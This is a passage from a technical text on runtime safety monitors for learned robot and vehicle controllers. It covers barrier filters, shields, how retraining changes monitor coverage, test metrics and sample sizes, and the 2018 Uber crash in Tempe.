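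Limiting the solver's steps saves time but can make the result less reliable. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) corrects a robot arm's commands using a neural network that estimates how safe each command is. Its search takes at most three steps and adds 1.3 milliseconds per cycle on average. Two standard optimisers with up to 100 steps brought the total time per cycle to 18 and 28 milliseconds, too long for an arm that needs a command every 16.7 milliseconds. However, the software scales the correction it finds and doesn't recheck the resulting command. The safety estimates were also wrong in 6 to 17% of the test cases, so the method can improve a controller's success rate but can't guarantee safety.

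An optimiser can also find that no solution exists. If somebody places a pallet 0.8 metres in front of the warehouse robot while it is moving at 2 m/s, $h$ is −0.8 and the barrier condition requires braking at 2.2 m/s², but the brakes can manage only 2 m/s². There is also no solution when conditions conflict, for example when a person ahead requires hard braking and a forklift close behind rules it out. A program that then returns an error or repeats its last command fails when the danger is greatest. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a fallback controller for such cases, even though a barrier filter otherwise doesn't need one.

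A predictive filter can fall back on the rest of its previous plan, which still leads to a safe end state if the model is right. Black-Box Simplex applies the same idea to every failure, including a late output.

Tearle and colleagues instead use soft constraints. Their solver can plan a path that crosses the edge of the track or misses the end states, but it adds a penalty that grows with the violation. The planning problem therefore always has a solution, and a model car can cross the line by a few millimetres without harm. For a robot moving between a person and a forklift, however, the penalty weights would determine how close it comes to each, so somebody has to choose them as carefully as any other safety requirement.

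## When the controller is learned or keeps learning

The company that runs the warehouse retrains the robot's network every few weeks and leaves the monitor and the brakes as they are. By the reasoning of Hobbs and colleagues, nobody has to verify the robot's safety again after such a change. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Every command passes through the monitor before it reaches the motors or brakes.
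2. The robot starts in a set $S$ of allowed states.
3. The monitor has the true present state and predicts the next one correctly.
4. The monitor accepts a command only if the predicted state lies in $S$. Otherwise the fallback acts.
5. From every state in $S$, the fallback keeps the robot in $S$.

As in the Simplex proof, it follows that the robot never leaves $S$. None of the five premises refers to the network, so if they all hold with the old network, they should still hold with the new one.

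The logic is sound, but in practice it requires correct sensing, a valid model of the machine, and a fallback that works from every state the monitor accepts. A real robot meets these requirements in most situations but not all. For example, the scanner can't see round a rack, and the assumed braking rate is wrong on a wet floor.

The network still matters because it determines how often the robot gets into situations in which a premise fails. A retrained network may have learned to save time by steering closer to corners, and the robot will then meet more people whom the scanner detects late. If the robot takes bends faster, its wheels may slip, and the certified model of Jäger and colleagues leaves out wheel slip. Sun and colleagues trained their stopping monitor on recordings of a humanoid doing one task, and a new controller could put the humanoid in postures that are not in those recordings.

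### A better driver in a less safe car

Engineers would like to calculate a vehicle's accident rate from how often the controller alone would crash and what share of those crashes the monitor prevents, measured separately. Suppose the target is one crash per million kilometres. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, takes about 3 million kilometres without a crash. But if the controller alone would crash once per 1,000 kilometres, the monitor has to prevent 99.9% of those crashes, and about 3,000 simulated hazards without a miss would show that. This takes far less testing, provided that the monitor still prevents the same share of crashes when the controller changes.

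Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether it does. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the simulator CARLA and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner and conventional software to estimate the distance and speed of obstacles, and braked when a collision was close. Each version drove 2,400 trips, covering 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

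They then replayed the trips with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If the monitor had been free to brake at any time, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the comparison would have been lost. These are the results for the default level of traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
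|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The last column is the crash rate without the monitor, multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor misses. This is 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12 at stage 2 and 0.29 × 0.43 = 0.125 at stage 5. The car with the monitor therefore became slightly less safe, even though the network alone had become much safer. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still missed the same share of crashes as at stage 2 would have predicted 0.29 × 0.24 = 0.07 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, little more than half the real figure.

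Crash counts over 1,000 kilometres show why. The stage 2 network would cause 500 crashes, of which the monitor prevents 380. The stage 5 network would cause 290, of which the monitor prevents 165. On balance, training removed 215 crashes that the monitor would have prevented and added 5 that it could not prevent.

The effect was larger with twice as many other vehicles on the road. From stage 2 to stage 5, crashes without the monitor fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. Coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, and crashes with the monitor rose by 18%, from about 0.17 to 0.20.

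Each level of traffic had 600 trips with at most one crash each, so chance could shift the coverage by a couple of percentage points. Chance can't explain a fall from 76% to 57%, but it could easily explain a rise from 0.12 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre. The 18% is harder to attribute to chance, and the crash rate rose from stage 2 to stage 5 at all four levels of traffic. The car did become safer over its whole training, from stage 1 to stage 5.

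Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles, because even their best car crashed about every eight kilometres. They present the study as proof that the effect exists and leave open how common it is. In their set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, although hard braking on a real road can cause a rear-end collision. Nobody seems to have published a replication, so the evidence comes from one network, one monitor and one simulator.

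The study doesn't refute the argument of Hobbs and colleagues. Let $h_i$ be how often the controller creates hazards of kind $i$, and $c_i$ the share of them that the monitor prevents. The accident rate is then

$$r = \sum_i h_i\,(1 - c_i)$$

If the five premises hold for every kind of hazard, every $c_i$ is 1 and $r$ is zero, whatever the controller does. The monitor in the simulation prevented at most 76% of crashes, so the five premises never held for every kind of hazard, and the mix of hazards mattered.

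Most real monitors are probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the warehouse monitor prevents 99% of collisions with people who approach in the open but only 20% of those with people who step out from behind a rack. The old network creates 90 hazards in the open and 10 at racks per year, which leaves 8.9 collisions. The new network handles open aisles far better but takes corners a little faster, so it creates 20 hazards in the open and 12 at racks, which leaves 9.8 collisions. Total hazards fell by two thirds, but monitor coverage dropped from 91% to 69% even though the monitor didn't change. An accident rate measured before retraining may therefore no longer hold afterward, although a proof about braking still would.

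### Learning behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a shield stops the network from trying dangerous actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) describe the usual way to build one in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. Engineers write down the safety requirement and a finite-state model of everything in the environment that bears on safety. Software then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the actions after which the environment could force a violation, however far in the future. The shield blocks those actions and permits all others.

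A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent, the learning program, chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. When outcomes depend partly on chance, complete safety may be impossible, so a probabilistic shield blocks an action only if its risk is above a threshold.

Shields work well during training. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. The shielded agent earned high rewards early and committed few violations, while the unshielded agent eventually performed its task reasonably well but kept falling in. In another environment, where an adversary hunted the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

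The model is hard to provide because it has to exist before the agent has explored anything. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses environments that engineers know only in part. Engineers prove safety in advance for a model with unknown parameters, and software narrows down the parameters while the agent runs, so the shield can become less restrictive. For the warehouse robot, the unknown parameter could be the grip of the floor. The shield added at most 15% to the training time. Engineers still have to supply the form of the model and a verified fallback.

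A shielded agent can also come to rely on its shield. If the shield always brakes for people, the warehouse network is never in a collision, so nothing trains it to brake. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this effect in agents that play a version of the game Snake. The shielded agents did better during training. After 270,000 training rounds, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield, and the agent that had trained unshielded beat all the others, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked.

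Even if the shield always stays on, relying on it is harmless only if it is perfect. Suppose the shield has 99.9% coverage, meaning it fails once in 1,000 interventions. If the network needs it once in 1,000 hours, there is one accident per million hours. If the network has learned to leave the braking to the same shield and needs it every hour, there is one accident per 1,000 hours.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield by applying it with a probability that shrinks over time, so the agent gradually experiences the consequences of its own bad choices. This is reasonable in a simulator or where a violation does little harm, but a robot among people can't learn this way.

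Another remedy is to train the controller to choose actions that don't activate the safety controller, as in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022). This should reduce interventions, but the network can achieve that either by driving more safely or by driving into the kinds of danger that the monitor fails to detect. Training on the monitor's alarms rewards both equally. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether such training would lower monitor coverage even further, and leave the question to future work. Such training seems likely to measurably change the mix of hazards, because the alarms carry no information about the hazards that the monitor misses.

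Some controllers keep learning after they enter service. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a verified controller, the teacher, takes over when the learning controller, the student, is about to take the machine out of the safe region. The teacher steers the machine back and corrects the student's learning. The student regains control only when the machine is close to the centre of a small region around the point of takeover, which leaves a margin for further errors.

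### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Some monitors for learned controllers are anomaly detectors, which look for unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong thing to detect, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. When they brightened photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% at one level of brightness and to 55% at the next. Nobody can say at which level the photographs became unfamiliar. If a monitor had rejected all of them at the first level, it would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

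They then asked how many of the network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They could simulate one because they had mixed the familiar and unfamiliar images themselves and knew which was which. The test covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Some sets showed objects that the network had never learned to name, so every answer on them was wrong. With those sets, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of known objects, or when an attacker had altered them.

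The detector would probably do much worse in operation, because unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in such a test. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of familiar images correctly, and one image in 100 shows something it has never learned. The network then gets 6.2% of all images wrong despite their being familiar, and another 1% wrong because they are unfamiliar. The perfect detector flags only the unfamiliar images, so it catches about one error in seven.

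Guérin and colleagues therefore want to judge monitors by the errors they catch. A retrained network makes different errors, so its ideal monitor is different too. A monitor judged this way depends on the network by definition, and the argument from controller independence doesn't apply to it.

The approaches can complement each other. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combine three monitors for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing:

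| Monitor | What it compares | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path | use outside the intended conditions |
| Unfamiliar input | the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and edges with the training images | images unlike the training data |
| Model error | the network's internal values with those recorded when it was right | signs that this network is making a mistake |

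Fog or a blurred lens changes the image but not the aircraft's position, so only the lower two monitors could detect it. Before training, Dario and colleagues also used the operating-domain check to remove the 36% of the 12,212 training images that lay outside the permitted approach path.

Perception errors and danger do not always occur together. If the warehouse network places a person 20 metres away half a metre too far to the left, no harm follows. The robot can also drive too fast when the network recognises everyone correctly. A monitor for perception errors can signal when the network's view of the aisle is unreliable, but the robot still needs the check on distance and speed.

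### Betting against a learned certificate

The monitor itself may be learned. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) proposes learned monitors that detect when changes after deployment make a component's performance a safety risk. Such a monitor needs checking as much as the network it monitors. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check one type of learned safety function while the machine is running.

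Their function $B(x)$ has the opposite sign to the barrier function $h$ of the earlier sections, so high values mean danger. It is a valid certificate if it is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most the value of $B$ at the start, so a run that begins at $B = 0.02$ has at most a 2% chance of leaving it.

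Engineers can build the first two conditions into $B$. The condition that $B$ doesn't rise on average depends on the machine, its surroundings and its controller, so a retrained controller or a new floor can make it false. If $B$ is a neural network trained on samples, the condition may have been false from the start.

Cao and colleagues test it by betting that $B$ will rise. The monitor starts every run with an imaginary capital $M_0 = 1$. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ from what it has observed so far in that run. If $B$ then changes by $\delta_{t+1}$, the capital becomes

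$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1})$$

A rise in $B$ increases the capital and a fall reduces it. The stake is always between 0 and $1/B$, and $B$ can't fall below zero, so the capital can't either. The monitor stakes more after a series of rises, and nothing if $B$ has recently been falling.

If the certificate is valid, $B$ doesn't rise on average, so no way of choosing the stakes makes a profit on average. A large capital is therefore evidence against the certificate. Suppose that the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha$ = 5%. The probability $p$ of a false alarm follows in four steps:

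1. With a valid certificate, the expected capital never grows. It starts at 1, so at any later time it is at most 1.
2. Let the monitor stop betting once the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Not betting is the same as a stake of zero, so the expected final capital is still at most 1.
3. In a fraction $p$ of runs, the final capital is at least $1/\alpha$. In all other runs it is at least zero. The expected final capital is therefore at least $p/\alpha$.
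4. Together, $p/\alpha \le 1$, and so $p \le \alpha$.

This result is Ville's inequality. It holds however long the run lasts and however often the monitor checks, and unlike conformal prediction it needs no calibration runs. The bound applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 200 trips a day with $\alpha$ = 5% could average up to ten false alarms a day. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces that limit but makes the monitor slower to react.

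The cap on the stake also limits how fast evidence can build up. As long as $B$ never falls, the capital can grow at most in proportion to it. If a run starts at $B = 0.02$, the capital can reach 10 by the time $B$ is 0.2. If it starts at 0.2, $B$ has to reach 2, and by then the machine may well have left the safe set. The test therefore works best for certificates with a very low stated risk.

Cao and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as turning every movement command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each task ten times with each fault. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. At an alarm, the arm stopped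 and locked its joints. Out of 180 faulty runs:

| | No stop | Stop at alarm | Updated controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Raised an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 exits from the workspace. It reduced the number of completed tasks by only two, but a faulty arm completed few tasks even without the stop. In most of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. There were no alarms in the fault-free runs, and the calculation took less than half a millisecond per step.

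The bound on false alarms in this trial was weaker than the 10% one might expect from $\alpha$. To get earlier alarms, Cao and colleagues started each run with a lower threshold of about 3.7 and let it rise to 10 by the end. The four steps above then give a limit of 1/3.7, or 27%. A constant threshold of 10 guarantees the 10% limit, but with it 40 runs became unsafe instead of 19.

An alarm also indicates only that the machine's movements are incompatible with the certificate, and the machine may still be safe. In one of their simulated systems, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and 47% of runs raised an alarm, but no run left the safe set. Conversely, a machine can drift towards danger without raising an alarm as long as its movements are compatible with the certificate.

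The last column of the table shows the other use of the alarms. Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the controller's output, and completed tasks rose from 12 to 101. They tested the correction on the same faults and starting positions, so the result is evidence that it can repair known faults, but not that it can handle new ones. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) takes a similar approach, in which a monitor collects violations and engineers use them to retrain both the controller and its certificate.

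### Choosing among several learned controllers

One driving network may perform well in rain and another at dusk. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to pick the safest network for the current conditions and to switch to a fail-safe controller if it rates none of them safe enough. This makes use of each network's strengths, which are lost when the networks' commands are averaged.

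The monitor describes the conditions by a list of numbers $\xi$, such as weather, time of day and distance to the next car. For each controller $c$ it estimates the probability of a violation as

$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid c, \xi) = \sigma(\theta_c^{\top}\xi)$$

where $\theta_c$ is a list of weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training takes place in a simulator. In every round, the software picks the combination of controller and conditions about which it is least certain, runs it, records whether the car broke the safety requirement, and adjusts the weights.

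Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the chosen controller's violation probability exceeds that of the best available controller by at most an amount proportional to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which falls by about 40% between 1,000 and 4,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the formula above describes the true probabilities, and even the best available controller may have a high violation probability.

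In the simulations, 15 networks had each learned to drive in different conditions. In the harder of two driving tasks, with pedestrians and other cars, averaging the networks' commands broke the safety requirement in almost 90% of runs. When the monitor was allowed to switch to the fail-safe needlessly in 30% of cases, about 70% of runs met the requirement in this task, and about 80% did in the easier steering task. When the tests included conditions that none of the networks had learned, every method without the fail-safe failed in more than half of the runs.

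So even in the better setting, with a fail-safe available, a fifth to a third of the runs broke the requirement. This monitor helps get more out of imperfect controllers, but it shouldn't be a car's only protection against hitting a pedestrian. A designer could back it up with a conventional monitor that checks distances regardless of which network is in control. The first monitor also can't distinguish conditions that look alike in its inputs. In one experiment, heavy rain at noon and heavy rain at sunset looked so similar that it often chose the network trained for the wrong one of the two.

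### What to check after an update

Zheng and colleagues describe when engineers can update a component without verifying the whole system again. Each component has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it promises about its outputs. If the updated component is shown to meet the same contract and the rules for exchanging data with its neighbours, the existing evidence for the rest of the system remains valid. Terrosi and colleagues are stricter, requiring engineers to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part.

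The two positions are compatible if the contract covers everything the monitor relies on, not only the timing and format of the network's commands. For example, if the safety figures assume that the robot meets at most ten people a year who step out from behind a rack, the contract should include that limit, and only a test of the new network can show whether it still holds.

How much engineers have to repeat depends on the kind of evidence:

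| Evidence | What it depends on | After retraining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the robot can stop in time | brakes, sensors, floor | keep the proof, and check that the new network stays within its assumptions |
| Measured monitor coverage | the mix of hazards the network creates | measure again with the new network |
| Detector of the network's errors | the network's internal values | refit and retest |
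| Learned certificate $B$ | network and machine together | retrain or test again |
| Monitor that chooses among networks | each network's violation rate | repeat the trials for the changed network |

Whether to release an update should depend on the accident rate of the robot and its monitor together, because Terrosi and colleagues' stage 5 car would have passed separate checks of its parts. They recorded each trip and replayed it with the monitor, which is a practical way to test the two together in a simulator.

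The robot's logs can give an early warning after release. If the monitor used to intervene mostly in open aisles and now intervenes mostly at corners, the mix of hazards has changed and the old coverage figure is out of date. An unchanged pattern is only weak evidence that the figure still holds, because the logs don't contain the hazards that the monitor missed.

All of this assumes a fixed version to test. Cao and colleagues keep the controller and the certificate unchanged during each run and update them only between runs. A warehouse operator could do the same by collecting data all week and installing a tested network on Sunday. A network that changes while the robot is driving leaves no time for a joint test. Its safety then depends entirely on the five premises, and the robot should drive only where engineers have good reason to believe all five hold.

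## Testing a monitor: missed hazards and false alarms

Engineers have to decide what counts as a success before they can test the warehouse robot's network and monitor together. For example, an alarm half a second before a collision is correct but too late to help the person in the aisle.

### What to count

A miss is a dangerous encounter in which the monitor doesn't intervene. A false alarm is an unnecessary intervention. Engineers can express false alarms as a share of all safe situations, as a share of all alarms, or as a number per hour, and the same monitor can look good on one measure and poor on another.

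Warning time runs from the alarm to when the violation would otherwise occur. When a person walks towards the warehouse robot, the monitor has to give about one second of warning.

To intervene successfully, a monitor must detect the hazard, raise the alarm in time, and trigger a fallback that works. If it detects 98% of hazards, 97% of those alarms are early enough, and the fallback then works 99% of the time, monitor coverage is 94%, compared with the 98% that a test of detection alone would show.

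Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that apply to the whole system. Let $S$ be the average safety score over the test cases and $M$ the average score for getting the job done. Then

$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{alone}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{monitored}}$$

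$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{alone}} - M_{\text{monitored}}$$

"Alone" means the system without its monitor, and "ideal" means the same system with perfect perception. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

Engineers have to choose the scores, so they have to state which errors matter. A car that reads a 30 sign as 20 is in less danger than one that reads a stop sign as 30. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures because accuracy, precision and recall don't account for some errors being more hazardous than others.

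Dario and colleagues applied a simple version to their three monitors for a runway-detecting network. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard of how closely it had to outline the runway. Safety gain is the share of all images that the monitor rightly rejected, residual hazard the share of wrong answers it let through, and availability cost the share of right answers it rejected. The last column gives the safety gain that a monitor would get by rejecting the same number of images at random:

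| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors halve the residual hazard, but they reject about 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have achieved most of the same reduction. Of the individual monitors, only the model-error monitor clearly beats random rejection.

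The comparison is a little unfair to the operating-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors, which don't examine the network's outputs. The operating-domain monitor is supposed to reject an aircraft outside the permitted approach path even if the network could handle the input correctly. In a second test, with artificial fog, blur and noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor achieved strong safety gains. Still, the table shows why a safety gain should always be reported with the accompanying loss of availability.

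### Why accuracy per check misleads

A robot's safety monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it is right in 99.5% of safe checks but still raises 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds, if each check is counted separately. Alarms this frequent would make the robot impractical to use.

False alarms usually come in runs, because whatever confused the scanner is still there a tenth of a second later. If a reflective jacket causes 30 wrong checks in a row, the same 0.5% false-alarm rate means six needless stops an hour. The rate per check doesn't determine how often the robot stops, so engineers should count each run as one false alarm.

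A detector can score well on some standard benchmark measures and still have no usable setting for a robot. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists one such measure, the share of bad inputs a detector finds when it accepts 95% of the good ones. At ten checks a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

A monitor can miss every hazard and still have high accuracy if hazards are rare. Suppose a robot has one dangerous encounter in an eight-hour shift, and the danger lasts three seconds. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right in 99.99% of its checks during that shift.

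Ranking monitors by the share of dangerous checks they detect can put the worse monitor first. For example, suppose a robot and a person have a three-second encounter in which all 30 checks are dangerous. One monitor raises the alarm only in the last eight checks, so it detects 27% of them, but the robot still hits the person. Another detects only 3% because it raises the alarm once, but it does so two seconds before contact and latches the stop, which prevents the collision.

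Guerin and colleagues measured how far the two ways of counting can diverge. In their simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a car that uses a neural network to detect people. The monitor stops the car if the camera image loses contrast or if detections change implausibly between images. They ran the scene 53 times with damaged images, adding smoke, sun glare or missing pixels, for example:

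| What counts as a failure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong detection in one image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident during the run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced the car's availability by 80%. Availability fell this much because the car stayed stopped after any alarm, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A car that could resume driving would lose less availability. However, the simulated car stopped instantly, which inflates the safety gain. The accident figures are also very uncertain, since only eight of the 53 runs (15%) had accidents, and preventing four of eight is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from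 16% to 84%.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that choose an emergency landing site from a camera image. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when judged by whether it rejected unsafe sites, but 34% when judged by where the drone would land, because it sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available.

### Test methods, from simulation to service

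Replaying the same situations with and without the monitor shows which accidents it prevents and which interventions were unnecessary. This requires a simulator in which people and sensor data respond to what the robot does. In a recording from a real warehouse, a person keeps walking as before even if the monitor would have braked, and the sensor data come from places the robot would no longer have reached. A recording can therefore show when the first alarm would have come, but not what would have happened next. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that testing a perception component on its own gives overly optimistic results. Simulations of the full system revealed safety violations that the separate tests had missed.

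Simulators have their own errors. For example, simulated people hesitate, turn back for a dropped glove or walk behind a trolley only if somebody has programmed them to.

Fault injection deliberately introduces faults, such as blurred images, missing laser readings, late commands or a brake that delivers half its force. It can test in an afternoon how the monitor handles faults that might take years to occur naturally. However, engineers choose which faults to inject and how often, so the 15% accident rate in the pedestrian simulation results from those choices and doesn't predict the accident rate of any real car.

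Targeted search uses software to look for situations that defeat the monitor. For the warehouse robot, it could vary the person's speed, the moment they step out and the grip of the floor, then simulate each combination and calculate its robustness value. The software concentrates on combinations with low values until it finds one with a negative value. This finds rare failures much faster than random trials. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some among the combinations it didn't try.

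To calculate how often a failure found this way would happen in service, engineers need to know how common its conditions are. Suppose people step out from behind a rack in one encounter in 1,000, and the engineers make this half of their 10,000 simulated encounters. The monitor fails in 250 of the 5,000 step-outs, or 5%, and in none of the 5,000 ordinary encounters. In service, step-outs would then cause a failure in 0.005% of all encounters, or one in 20,000. For ordinary encounters, 5,000 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.06%. That is twelve times the rate from step-outs, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary encounters.

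Hardware trials use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so they can reveal what the model left out, as they did for the path-following robot of Jäger and colleagues. But they are slow and expensive, and a foam dummy on a rail has to replace the person. A few dozen runs can expose a bad monitor but are too few to establish a low miss rate.

Field data come from the real mix of people, floors and faults, but nobody knows for certain what was in front of the robot. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the oracle problem, and engineers usually handle it by recording everything and having people label it later. A prevented accident is also hard to recognise, because the log records only that the robot braked and nothing happened. Engineers can count false alarms without disturbing the work by running a new monitor disconnected from the brakes and recording its alarms.

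### How many tests are enough

A demand is a situation in which an accident would follow if the monitor did nothing. Suppose the monitor misses each demand with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it passes $n$ demands without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $p$, engineers need enough demands to make this probability at most 5%:

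$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Miss rate to rule out | Demands without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number is always close to $3/p$. If each robot has one demand a week, a fleet of 58 robots needs about a year to collect 2,995 demands.

A single miss raises the number of demands needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473, if the engineers leave the monitor unchanged. If they repair it, they have a new monitor and should start again with new demands, because passing the old ones may only show that they fixed those particular cases. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 demands.

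The arithmetic assumes independent demands that represent the conditions of use, and data from a road or a factory rarely fit that description. The same 30 people may walk the same aisles every day. If the scanner has trouble with one person's dark overalls, it has trouble every time that person comes past. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups. If each group contributes $m$ observations with a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ observations are worth about

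$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 3,000 demands, 100 from each of 30 people, and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 144. The engineers thought they had enough data to rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, but they don't have enough to rule out 1%.

Simulation doesn't avoid this. If the software is deterministic, running one scenario 299 times gives the same result every time. Successive checks within one encounter don't count separately either. The demands also depend on the controller, and Terrosi and colleagues found that improving the controller can lower the monitor's coverage.

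Most driving places no demand on a monitor. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before March 2018. If these trips had been independent and free of fatal crashes, the formula would support a claim that the fatal-crash rate was below one in 16,700 trips. But the trips would provide almost no evidence of how the cars handled people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which Uber's vehicle operators reported encountering only occasionally.

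### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was controlling itself while an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did:

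| Time before impact | Speed | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | predicts a collision with a bicycle and starts to suppress braking |
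| 0.2 s | 41 mph | ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object and never detected that she was walking across the road.

The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. The design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and it didn't alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

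If the situation was still dangerous after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was a little over 20 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph and the impact energy to roughly a quarter. But if braking could increase at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed its limit on how quickly the brakes could act, which makes sense for passenger comfort but not in an emergency.

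The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but it criticised combining the delay with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. Uber had dealt with false alarms by relying on the operator, but had not made sure that she was watching.

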